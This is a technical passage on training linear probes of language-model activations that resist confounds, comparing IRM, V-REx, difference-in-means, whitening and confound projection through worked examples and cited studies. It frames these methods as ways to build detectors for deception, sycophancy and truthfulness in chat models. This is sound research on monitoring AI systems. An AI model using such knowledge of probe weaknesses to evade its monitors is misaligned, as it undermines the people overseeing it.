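where the second term adds up the squared differences between matrix entries. When a whole network is being trained, this changes the features. With fixed activations, neither term depends on w, so the penalty is a constant and has no effect on the probe.

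It has an effect only if applied to the probe's scores, where it becomes

(w·(μ_A − μ_B))² + (wᵀ(C_A − C_B)w)².

This penalizes differences in the mean and variance of the scores between the two environments. In the running example the means are already equal, and the penalty reduces to (w₁w₂)². It is zero when either weight is zero, so a probe that uses only the confound incurs no penalty. That probe has a mean loss of 0.28, lower than the core-only probe's 0.33, so training with a strong matching penalty selects it, even though it is the worst possible probe for the minority groups.

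Matching the scores separately within each class fixes the problem. The positive class has a mean score of w₁ + 5ρw₂, which is the same in both environments only if the confound's weight is zero. The table compares the penalties when each is very strong, the core noise has variance 0.5 and the correlations are 0.9 and 0.8:

| Objective | Weights | Mean loss | Minority-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
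| Plain training | (0.363, 0.107) | 0.18 | 25% |
| IRM | (0.5, 0.070) | 0.20 | 66% |
| V-REx | (0.667, 0) | 0.33 | 92% |
| Matching scores overall | (0, 0.168) | 0.28 | 0% |
| Matching scores within each class | (0.667, 0) | 0.33 | 92% |

Arjovsky and colleagues object to matching because the distribution of a useful feature can change between environments. If 80% of statements in one dataset are true and 20% in another, a good truth probe should give different average scores on the two. Overall matching penalizes this difference. Matching within classes doesn't, but it still penalizes a probe if its scores for true and false statements are further apart in one dataset than in the other.

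Training the whole network with such methods doesn't necessarily remove the differences between environments either. *OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) fitted linear probes to image networks trained with 22 domain-generalization algorithms, to predict which domain an image came from. The probes beat chance on all four datasets, though only slightly on Colored MNIST.

### Too few environments

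A real confound may occupy many directions. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) analyses a linear model in which the confound has several dimensions and its relation to the label varies between environments. If there are more environments than confound dimensions, IRM recovers the invariant predictor. Otherwise, some solution that uses the confound satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor. (The running example has two environments and one confound dimension but falls outside the theorem's assumptions, since its environments differ only in correlation.)

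In *A Constrained Bayesian Approach to Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) construct a probe that exploits this shortage of environments. In their model, the confound separates the classes along a different random direction in each environment. With many confound dimensions, these directions are almost orthogonal. Their sum is a weight vector that classifies every training environment well, because each environment's own direction separates its classes and the others hardly interfere. If there are 1,000 confound coordinates and five environments, and the class averages typically lie 0.2 noise standard deviations from zero on each coordinate, this probe misclassifies about 0.2% of examples in each training environment. Its accuracy is close to chance in a new environment with its own random direction.

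This probe is nearly optimal for plain training, group DRO and variance penalties, and it nearly satisfies the IRM condition. Its error and the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes both shrink exponentially as the ratio of confound dimensions to environments grows. The probe in effect memorizes environments rather than individual examples, so collecting more examples from the same environments doesn't rule it out under these objectives.

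Nobody knows how many confound dimensions a language model's activations contain for a given concept, so researchers can't check this condition directly. Assuming that it holds with five or ten source datasets would be optimistic.

### When the probe fits everything

With thousands of coordinates and few examples, the penalties can also disappear during training. If every example has the same margin m, the derivative that IRMv1 penalizes has size m/(1 + e^m) under logistic loss. It is zero at m = 0, rises to 0.28 at m = 1.28, and then falls to 0.033 at m = 5 and 0.0005 at m = 10. Once a probe separates the training data, scaling up its weights shrinks the penalty toward zero without changing the probe's direction. V-REx has the same problem, because the loss approaches zero in every environment and so does the variance between environments.

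*Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when IRMv1 is trained with an L2 penalty on separable data, the direction of w converges to a max-margin solution as the L2 penalty shrinks toward zero. Plain training has the same limit. In the example with 1,000 training examples and a very large number of noise coordinates, IRM would therefore end up close to the half-and-half probe. Like group weights, invariance penalties need strong regularization, early stopping or many more examples than coordinates to have an effect.

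When margins are below 1.28, a probe can instead reduce the penalty by moving its scores toward zero, and a probe that scores every example zero has no penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results that look like this. On three classification tasks, IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, which is the loss a constant score of zero gives. Changing the optimization method, but not the objective, lowered the test loss to 0.47 on one version of Colored MNIST.

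People often train without a strong penalty at first. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) trains for 190 steps before applying a penalty weight between 10,000 and 100,000, then continues to step 1,000. This gives the model time to move away from zero. If a probe can separate its training data, though, waiting too long may let the margins grow so large that the penalty has no effect.

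### Conditions that help

Comparing environments may still work despite these failures. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong et al., 2022) derives two necessary conditions for methods that infer groups from the training data and then penalize differences between them.

First, the groups must expose every useful part of the confound. An invariant classifier will use any confound feature that predicts the label equally well in all groups. Chen and colleagues give an example with two confounds, one more accurate than the other. Splitting the data into examples that a biased classifier gets right and wrong exposes the stronger confound but leaves the weaker one looking stable. Kumar's added writing styles had a similar problem because they all shared the same system prompts.

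The second condition is that all groups have the same label proportions. When an existing method inferred groups on MultiNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in another. With such groups, a classifier that satisfies the invariance constraint can't be free of the confound. Chen and colleagues solve this by reweighting the labels within each group. Their method also chooses groups in which a biased classifier's prediction is independent of the label. It outperformed the existing method with four different invariance penalties, including IRMv1 and V-REx.

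Both conditions hold in the two-solution example, since the labels are balanced and the confound's accuracy changes. IRMv1 still selects the confounded probe because it only penalizes a single scale factor, which is weaker than the full invariance constraint the conditions were meant for.

Qiao and Low found that these penalties resist label noise in synthetic data, which is a second argument for using them. Their theory explains why plain training does not. In the example with 1,000 training examples, a probe on the core coordinate has nothing to memorize, while a probe on the confound has to memorize the 100 exceptions. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the core probe has to memorize 200 examples and the confound probe 260, so the core probe's advantage shrinks from 100 examples to 60. Noise can therefore make plain training favor the confound if the confound requires a shorter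 weight vector.

The V-REx penalty may counteract this through its effect on the gradient. With m environments, V-REx multiplies each environment's gradient by 1 + (2β/m)(R_e − the average loss). If the loss in one environment falls far enough below the average, this factor becomes negative and training pushes that loss back up. The probe then can't memorize one dataset much faster than the others. It can still memorize all of them at the same rate, so the penalty helps most before the probe has fitted the training data.

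### A test on a fixed language model

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on what is effectively a probe. They fed texts to DistilBERT, a small language model (66 million parameters), averaged its final activations over all tokens, and trained only a linear classifier on the 768-coordinate average. The tasks were to tell helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews, sort AG News articles into four topics, and distinguish thriller from romance plots on IMDB.

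They created two training environments and a test environment for each of three kinds of shortcut:

- A word that follows the label. They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common function words throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of examples in one environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- A hidden common cause. A hidden variable changed some labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misrepresented this variable in 1% and 10% of training examples, and in every test example.
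- Selection. They left the texts as they were, but chose examples so that an existing property, such as length or star rating, matched the label in 70% and 90% of training examples and in none of the test examples.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with plain training before the arrow and IRM after it.

| | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word that follows the label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
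| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases. These results are much more favourable than those for image networks on DomainBed, partly because of the experimental design. The training sets have at least 70,000 examples for 768 coordinates, so the probe can't memorize them, and the two environments were built to differ in exactly the shortcut that reverses in the test. When Grunenwald and colleagues reduced this difference, the benefit generally shrank, and with no difference IRM has no instability to detect. They also cite earlier work by Dranker and colleagues, who saw little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but more when they built them around a known bias.

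Label noise also affected how IRM compared with plain training. In the tests used to choose λ, where the inserted word followed the label, plain training got 80.7% on AG News with no labels flipped, and IRM got 73.3% at the chosen setting. With 20% of labels flipped, plain training fell to 41.0% and IRM got 80.2%. On the other two datasets, IRM did better even without noise.

Grunenwald and colleagues also ran an experiment on a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and chose examples so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had their profession's more common gender. Everyone in the test set had the less common one. They also flipped 25% of the training labels. Averaged over ten pairs, accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8%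 to 47%, which is still below chance.

Actors' names in film reviews were harder to correct for. In training, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The penalty also overcorrected for positive reviews, which became about 5 points easier to classify when they contained the misleading name, so the probe was treating a name associated with negative reviews as a sign of a positive one.

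The hidden-cause results call for some caution. In the tests used to choose λ, plain training beat every version of IRM on all three datasets and at all four noise levels for that shortcut. On AG News, plain training scored between 78% and 88% in these tests, compared with 24.4% in the main results. Grunenwald and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they write that IRM was consistently better.

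They also chose λ by accuracy on the shifted test data, which a researcher facing an unknown confound doesn't have. Choosing among 50, 75, 100 and 125 usually made only a modest difference, but the useful range varied more between tasks. They used 1,000 for the biographies, while the best overall accuracy on the actor reviews came at 10. Ordinary validation data would not have helped, because on familiar data IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than plain training in all nine main comparisons. To choose λ without the test set, a researcher needs another dataset in which the confound is weaker or reversed.

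The experiments cover topics, genres and sentiment in a small model, not truth or deception in a large chat model. Deception datasets also tend to have far fewer examples and more coordinates, and the penalties are most likely to vanish under those conditions. It makes sense to check whether plain training already fits every training example before trying IRM on such a probe. If it does, the penalty will have little effect until the researcher adds regularization or reduces the number of coordinates.

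## Pulling the probe toward the difference in means, or whitening instead

Most of the remedies described so far need several datasets or labels for the confound. A researcher with one dataset and no idea what the confound might be can still change how the probe's direction is computed. They can use the difference in means, regularize the probe toward it, or whiten the activations before fitting. Whitening moves the probe along the same scale as the first two options, but in the opposite direction.

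### One scale with two ends

The scale is the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative class, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w points along the difference in means. When λ is zero, w is the direction of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects the difference in means for how much the activations vary in each direction. Ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) gives the directions in between.

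In the running example the two coordinates are uncorrelated within a class, so the formula works on each one separately. It divides half the difference in means, 1 for the core coordinate and 4 for the confound, by the coordinate's within-class variance plus λ. The core coordinate has a within-class variance of only 0.01. The confound's is 9.25, because 10% of the examples in each class are exceptions that lie far from the rest. The weights are therefore

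1/(0.01 + λ) and 4/(9.25 + λ).

The table gives the probe's score on a typical minority example with label +1, with the core weight scaled to 1. The score must be positive for the probe to classify the example correctly.

| λ | Weight on core | Weight on confound | Score of a minority example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 1 | 0.004 | +0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | +0.76 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 0.20 | about 0 |
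| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.1 | −9.4 |
| very large (difference in means) | 1 | 4 | −19 |

Using the covariance of all examples together, rather than within each class, gives the same directions. With that covariance, the weights at λ = 0 are (0.973, 0.004).

The probe stops classifying the minority groups correctly when λ exceeds 0.48, which is small compared with the confound's variance but 48 times the core coordinate's. Adding λ to both variances removes most of the core coordinate's advantage from having lower variance, so the confound outweighs it because its difference in means is larger.

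### How regularization moves a probe along the scale

As in the first section, a very strong L2 penalty keeps logistic regression in the range where its loss is almost linear, and the probe ends up at the difference in means. For a small margin m, the loss is approximately

0.693 − m/2 + m²/8.

The linear term falls fastest along the average of y times x. With balanced classes, this average is half the difference in means, so a strong penalty τ‖w‖² makes w approximately that average divided by 4τ.

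Keeping the m² term gives the formula above with λ = 8τ, which suggests that logistic regression starts to misclassify the minority groups at a τ of about 0.06. The approximation is rough there because the majority margins are no longer small. Solving the logistic problem directly, without the small noise, shows that misclassification starts at a τ of about 0.04.

A weak penalty doesn't guarantee a probe at the other end of the scale. In the version of the running example with a very large number of noise coordinates, raising one example's margin by s through memorization adds s²/400 to the squared length of w. The max-margin probe minimizes the squared weights on the core and confound coordinates plus the total that memorization adds, and with n examples this is the same problem as ridge regression with λ = 400/n. With 1,000 examples, λ is 0.4, just below the value at which the probe starts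 getting new exceptions wrong, which is why that probe gave them a score of 0.07. With 800 examples, λ is 0.5 and the probe gets new exceptions wrong. With 10,000, λ is 0.04, far below the switching value.

With few examples and many coordinates, even an unregularized probe is therefore pushed toward the difference in means. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regression to honest and dishonest responses from Llama 3.3 70B, using 50 training scenarios. The resulting direction was close to the difference in means at every layer, which this effect may explain.

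Researchers can also pull a probe toward the difference in means explicitly. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the penalty is

κ‖w − (w·u)u‖²,

where κ sets its strength. It applies only to the part of w that lies outside the direction u, so the scores don't have to shrink as κ grows. With squared loss, this penalty produces exactly the same directions as the formula with λ = κ, and only the length of w is different. Someone who has already tried a range of L2 strengths therefore has little to gain from it except more sensible probabilities. In the running example with logistic loss, a very large κ gives weights of about (0.11, 0.44). The probe then assigns a probability of about 90% to its answer in all four groups, and in both minority groups the answer is wrong.

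Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods for inferring groups, has a similar term. Holstege and colleagues' implementation penalizes the squared distance between w and the weights of the network's original last layer. If the original layer relied on a confound, a strong penalty would preserve that reliance.

### What the difference in means protects against

The formula needs the covariance matrix, and probe datasets are often too small to estimate it. With 8,192 coordinates, the matrix has 33.6 million distinct entries, whereas the difference in means has 8,192. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the sample has no variation in some directions, so Σ has no inverse.

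The covariance estimate can be poor even when its inverse exists. For example, with 1,000 examples and 900 independent noise coordinates of equal variance, a standard result on random matrices implies that the direction that varies least in the sample has a measured variance of about 0.3% of the true value. LDA divides by this measured variance, so it overweights a meaningless direction by a factor of almost 400. A positive λ limits the damage by keeping every variance above a minimum, and the difference in means avoids the division.

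That is a good reason to use the difference in means with a small dataset, but it doesn't address confounds. A confound's weight depends on how far apart the class averages are on it, and a confound that correlates with the label separates those averages. Estimating the means more precisely only brings the probe closer to (1, 4).

LDA doesn't reliably remove a confound either. It gives the confound a low weight here because the exceptions make the confound vary within each class. If the confound agreed with the label in every training example, its within-class variance would fall to 0.25. Both coordinates would then have the same amount of noise relative to their size, and the probe would do no better than chance on new exceptions. LDA also depends on the core coordinate having little noise. With a core noise variance of 0.5, as in the previous section, and a correlation of 0.8, it classifies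 only about 45% of minority examples correctly.

### A second feature that overlaps with the target

*The Geometry of Truth* gives a different argument for the difference in means, one that applies even when the data has no confounds. Logistic regression can miss the direction that represents truth when the direction of an unrelated feature isn't orthogonal to it.

Suppose the activation of a statement is y × (1, 0) + f × (0.5, 0.5), where f is +1 or −1 and is unrelated to truth. Averaging over a class cancels f, so the difference in means points along the truth direction, (1, 0). The max-margin direction is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. It cancels f within each example, so every example has the same margin.

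Both probes classify all of these examples correctly. If f becomes three times as large in a new dataset, the difference in means gets half the examples wrong, while the tilted probe still gets all of them right. If instead the new dataset has another unrelated feature that moves the second coordinate by 2 in either direction, the tilted probe gets half the examples wrong, while the difference in means is unaffected. Correcting for f is useful as long as new data vary in the same way as the training data.

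*The Geometry of Truth* follows this logic with its mass-mean probe, a classifier based on the difference in means. It applies the covariance correction to new examples from the training dataset but uses the plain difference on other datasets. It also proves that, with unlimited data and normally distributed classes that have the same covariance, the corrected probe has the same direction as logistic regression.

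The overlap argument is about finding the direction that the model uses, which is a separate goal from classifying well. To test whether probes find that direction, *The Geometry of Truth* added probe directions to the activations of LLaMA 2 models while they judged Spanish–English translations. An effect of 0 means that adding the direction to a false statement changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model called the false statement true as confidently as it did true ones. For probes trained on statements about cities, logistic regression had an effect of 0.13 on the 13B model, and the difference in means had an effect of 0.77. On the 70B model, the effects were close, at 0.55 and 0.58. Across four truth datasets and two models, the difference in means had the larger average effect in seven of the eight combinations, although both kinds of probe classified these translations about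 equally well.

A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth. The same experiment included probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text, which were poor truth classifiers overall. Yet the difference-in-means direction from that text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. Likelihood and truth are highly correlated in the translation data, so the intervention may have worked through that correlation.

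Later work shows that the difference in means isn't always the best direction for steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. It added directions to transcripts, asked the model whether a behaviour was present, and measured how far the answer shifted. The difference in means had the strongest effect for deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, but for sycophancy, a logistic probe that learns which tokens to weight did better. For the first two behaviours, the text that the model went on to write barely changed on new data, even where its judgement of the transcripts did. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best one for steering. A researcher who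 only wants a detector therefore has little reason to choose a direction by its steering effect.

### Which one detects better on new data

The early evidence is mixed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the difference in means transferred worse than logistic regression on the 7B model and about as well on the two larger ones. von Rütte and colleagues found logistic regression clearly more accurate, but they tested on examples from the same datasets they trained on, where fitting the details of the training data helps a probe. Ying and colleagues compared how well different types of probe transferred between truth domains and chose logistic regression.

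*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) is the best recent test of how probes handle a change in style. The researchers paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, an abbreviated clinical note and casual internet language. They trained probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions of 400 questions. The medical content is the same in every style, so a drop in AUROC shows the effect of the writing.

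These are AUROCs averaged over the four models:

| Style | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (training style) | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Clinical note | 0.673 | 0.731 |
| Casual | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Mean | 0.721 | 0.724 |

The figures outside the textbook row include results on rewritten versions of the training questions. On questions that played no part in training, the difference in means beat logistic regression by 0.070 on clinical notes and did better there in all four models. Logistic regression was slightly ahead in the other styles. Mishra and colleagues compared both probes at the layer where logistic regression did best on held-out textbook statements, which may slightly favour logistic regression, especially in the textbook row.

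The pattern was stronger with activations from the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question. The difference in means then scored 0.118 higher on clinical notes and 0.054 higher on casual text, but 0.072 lower on textbook prose. It seems to trade some accuracy on the training style for a smaller loss on the most unfamiliar one.

Mishra and colleagues blame the L2 penalty, which they think makes the logistic probe overweight the textbook data. That is hard to reconcile with the derivation above, in which a stronger penalty moves logistic regression toward the difference in means. More likely, the penalty was too weak. Their setting of C = 1.0 corresponds to a τ of about 0.0006 for 800 training examples, under the usual software convention. A penalty that weak could let the probe fit details of textbook prose that don't carry over to shorthand. Testing a range of penalties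 would show which explanation is right.

Adding data in the missing style worked about as well as changing the probe. When Mishra and colleagues trained logistic regression on an equal mix of all four styles, its AUROC on clinical notes rose by about 0.08 on average. The difference in means achieved most of that gain without training on any clinical notes, which makes it attractive when the researcher can't collect data in the new style.

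The logistic probe's AUROC fell most, by 0.21 to 0.561, when it was tested on another exam dataset, MedMCQA. Changing the writing style lowered it by 0.095 on average, and testing on unfamiliar medical specialties lowered it by 0.031. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of the original exam, with the answers unchanged, left the AUROC at 0.559, but it rose to 0.727 when Claude rewrote the answers as well. This suggests that the probe partly depends on how the answers were written, though it doesn't isolate a cause, because the rewritten set shares many conventions with the training data. The difference in means would pick up that kind of confound too.

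The better method varies across safety-relevant behaviours. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes per behaviour and tested them on new datasets. For deception, the best logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.722 and the best difference-in-means probe 0.696. For high-stakes situations, the AUROCs were 0.774 and 0.737. For sycophancy, a difference-in-means probe did best, at 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio picked the layers using difference-in-means probes, which gives that method a small advantage throughout.

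The way of combining tokens affected scores more than the type of probe did. On deception, logistic regression scored 0.722 when it averaged over all response tokens and 0.571 when it read only the last one. For sycophancy, reading the last token worked best because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words. Bajwa and Poesio caution that the sycophancy probes may partly detect replies that echo the user, since the experiments didn't separately compare honest agreement with sycophantic agreement.

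These comparisons don't favour one method consistently. The gaps of about 0.03 for deception and high stakes come from one small model and a few test sets, so they are a weak guide to other behaviours. The clinical-note result is larger and holds across four models, but it concerns unfamiliar wording rather than a known confound.

### Whitening

Whitening moves the probe toward the other end of the scale. It rotates the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, giving each a variance of 1. Holstege and colleagues use this to remove the advantage that the L2 penalty and the max-margin solution give to large-scale features.

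Let V_k be the variance of the activations along direction k, and c_k the probe's weight on that direction after whitening. The squared length of the original weight vector is then

‖w‖² = the sum over k of c_k²/V_k.

Dividing by V_k reduces the penalty for using high-variance directions. A probe fitted on whitened activations instead minimizes the sum of c_k², which penalizes all directions equally.

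Whitening also stops λ from changing the direction of w. The covariance matrix of whitened activations is the identity, so adding λ to its diagonal only rescales w. The probe keeps the LDA direction, which is (0.973, 0.004) in the running example, at every λ, so strong regularization no longer makes it misclassify the minority groups.

In the original coordinates, the whitened penalty is the variance of the probe's scores. For centered data this is essentially the average squared margin, so training avoids making some margins much larger than others. A probe that relies on the confound has such uneven margins, large on the majority and small or negative on the exceptions. Holstege and colleagues also show that spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the average squared score, is equivalent to whitening with an L2 penalty. Spectral decoupling doesn't require computing or inverting a covariance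 matrix.

Standardization, the more common practice, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation but leaves the correlations between coordinates. It would be enough in the running example, where the confound has its own coordinate. In a real network, a feature is usually spread over many coordinates. If we rotate the running example by 45 degrees, the two new coordinates have variances of 17.1 and 9.1, and standardizing them has little effect.

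### Estimating the covariance for whitening

Whitening depends on the covariance matrix, so it has the problem that the difference in means avoids. The problem is worst when there are about as many coordinates as examples, because some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening inflates them until the probe can fit the labels with noise. Holstege and colleagues give a formula for how much noise this adds to the score of a new example, where a typical score is about 1. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.99 when there are 1% more noise coordinates than examples, but a harmless 0.10 when there are twice as many.

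When there are far more coordinates than examples, whitening by the raw sample covariance can leave the probe unchanged. It puts all training examples equally far apart, and the probe becomes the shortest w that gives each of them a margin of exactly 1. In the running example with 1,000 examples and a very large number of noise coordinates, plain training already gives that probe, so new exceptions still score 0.07. Holstege and colleagues prove that the whitened probe approaches (0.973, 0.004), but their proof lets the number of examples grow without limit while the total noise stays fixed, so 400/n goes to zero on its own.

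They therefore whiten with a better estimate of the covariance, called nonlinear shrinkage. It keeps the sample's directions but adjusts the variance along each one separately, to bring the whole matrix as close as possible to the true one. Adding the same λ to every variance is simpler, and leads back to the formula at the start of this section. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, the whitened probe was almost perfect in every group as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there were more, it was still much better than plain training. On real data, the results with shrinkage did not differ significantly from those with the raw sample covariance.

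### What whitening achieved on real data

Holstege and colleagues fitted logistic probes to last-layer activations, using image networks for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI. They chose the L2 strength by validation accuracy averaged over the classes, so the basic comparison needed no confound labels for fitting or tuning.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization, so standardizing evidently lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardization did as well as whitening on CelebA.

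To see why the datasets differ, they measured the variance of a probe's scores divided by the squared length of its weight vector. In the running example, this is 25.7 for the difference in means and 1.01 for the core-only probe. Plain probes also had high values on the real data, and whitening lowered these values on all three datasets. On MultiNLI, whitening therefore moved the probe away from the large-variance directions but left its worst-group accuracy about the same. The confound there is negation words, which may not be a large-variance feature and may be partly necessary for the task.

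Whitening added less to methods that already deal with the confound. It improved both last-layer retraining with balanced groups and automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to either on CelebA or MultiNLI. With NeuronTune, which removes coordinates that are unusually active when the network makes mistakes, whitening lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

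The size of the balanced samples may help explain the retraining results. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 13 images, so each balanced sample has only 52, compared with 728 examples on CelebA and 3,678 on MultiNLI. Large-variance directions have the greatest advantage when examples are scarce, and whitening helped on Waterbirds, which has the smallest samples, but three datasets are too few to confirm the connection.

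All of these networks had already been fine-tuned on the probe's task. A truth or deception probe uses a language model that wasn't trained on the probe's labels, and it usually has far fewer training examples than the 4,795 in the Waterbirds training set. It is an open question whether whitening gives similar gains for these probes.

### When the large-variance direction is the target

Whitening discards information about scale, which helps only if scale was misleading. To see both cases, we can multiply the core coordinate of the running example, instead of the confound, by five. The table shows accuracy on the minority groups, with either the original core noise or the larger amount used earlier.

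| Enlarged coordinate | Variance of core noise before enlarging | Difference in means | LDA or ideal whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confound | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| Core | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Confound | 0.5 | 0% | 45% |
| Core | 0.5 | 91% | 45% |

LDA divides out the scale of each coordinate, so it gives the same result whichever coordinate is larger. This does no harm when the core coordinate is clean, but a noisy core coordinate predicts the training labels only slightly better than the confound does (about 92% against 90%). LDA then relies on both about equally, and they roughly cancel on minority examples. The difference in means gives more weight to the larger coordinate, so it avoids this problem when the core coordinate is larger, but whitening the data removes that advantage.

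In a language model, the choice of data partly determines which case applies. Each truth dataset in *The Geometry of Truth* uses fixed sentence templates and covers one topic, so little varies besides truth. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separate along the two directions with the most variance, so whitening would remove a helpful preference for those directions. In a diverse collection of conversations, topic, length and format probably vary much more than truthfulness.

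The choice of token also matters. *The Geometry of Truth* reads activations at the punctuation mark that ends a statement. When it used the last word instead, the directions of greatest variance sometimes reflected which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Whitening would help more with activations taken at the last word.

Full whitening also amplifies the directions along which activations vary least. Ying and colleagues found that activations with 8,192 coordinates vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so whitening would scale up thousands of minor directions to match them. Some of these may carry the target concept, but a few hundred examples are too few to distinguish those from noise. A moderate λ keeps most of the correction for the large directions and inflates the small ones less. The researcher can choose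 λ by holding out one dataset at a time, provided at least one dataset breaks the link between the confound and the label.

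## Projecting out known confounds and restricting the probe to a subspace

Whitening makes every direction equally cheap to use, but it leaves the confound available to the probe. A researcher who knows what the confound is can remove its direction from the activations before fitting. The procedure has five steps:

1. Label the confound for some examples, for instance whether each answer is long or short.
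2. Estimate the direction, or directions, along which the activations differ between the confound's values.
3. Remove those directions from the training activations.
4. Fit the probe for the target concept on what is left.
5. Apply the same transformation to new activations, keeping the means and directions from step 2.

Projecting out the confounds adds no computation when the probe is in use. The projection multiplies the centered activation by a fixed matrix P, so the score is w·P(x − μ) + b, which equals (Pᵀw)·x plus a constant. The researcher can store Pᵀw as the probe's weight vector and run it on unmodified activations.

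In the running example, half the difference between the average activations for a = +1 and a = −1 is (0.8, 5). The first entry isn't zero because the confound and label agree in 90% of examples, so removing this direction would also remove part of the target concept. With equal weight on all four groups, the estimate is (0, 5). Removing that direction sets the confound coordinate to zero, so the probe can use only the core coordinate, which is right in every group.

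A researcher who can balance the groups could also just fit the probe on the balanced data. Projection has a clearer advantage when the training data contain no exceptions, which rules out group weighting. The researcher can still estimate the confound's direction from other texts, which need labels only for the confound. If the confound and the target concept are unrelated in those texts, the estimate is (0, 5) again. This only works if the confound shifts the activations in the same direction in those texts as in the training data.

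### A single orthogonal projection

Let m₊ and m₋ be the average activations for the two values of the confound, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points from m₋ to m₊. An orthogonal projection subtracts each activation's component along u:

x′ = x − (u·x)u

Projecting out the difference between the averages of a confound's two groups makes those averages identical. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls this mean projection. A confound with k values needs k − 1 such projections.

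Any probe fitted on x′ has the same average score for both values of the confound, since the averages differed only along u. Mean projection therefore amounts to fitting the probe under the constraint that these two average scores are equal. This is like applying the score-matching penalty from the section on environments with infinite strength, using confound values instead of environments.

### Iterative nullspace projection

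Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find the directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats these steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weight vector c to predict the confound.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (c·x)c/‖c‖².
3. Fit a new classifier on the projected activations and return to step 2. Stop when the classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

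For a two-valued confound, each round i removes one direction cᵢ, and all the removed directions are orthogonal. After k rounds the combined matrix is P = I − Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ/‖cᵢ‖².

INLP usually needs several rounds because a max-margin classifier depends only on the examples near its boundary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that removing the classifier's direction can leave most of the two classes separable, and the next classifier then finds the remaining difference. INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender in a set of word vectors, while mean projection needed one. The number of rounds evidently depends on the classifier as well as the concept, which calls into question Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

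The stopping rule makes INLP remove too much when the confound and label are correlated. In the running example, the first classifier uses the confound coordinate, so the first round removes it. The core coordinate still predicts the confound with 90% accuracy, so INLP would remove it next. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a refinement that trains each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class. The label is constant within a class, so in this example the core coordinate carries no information about the confound there, and INLP stops after one round.

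### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove exactly when removal is complete. A linear classifier can't beat a constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. (Here the classes are the confound's values.)

This follows from the previous section's expansion of the logistic loss, which shows that near w = 0 the loss falls fastest along the difference in means. If the means differ, a small step in that direction lowers the loss, so some linear classifier beats a constant. If the means are equal, no small step away from w = 0 lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no large step does either.

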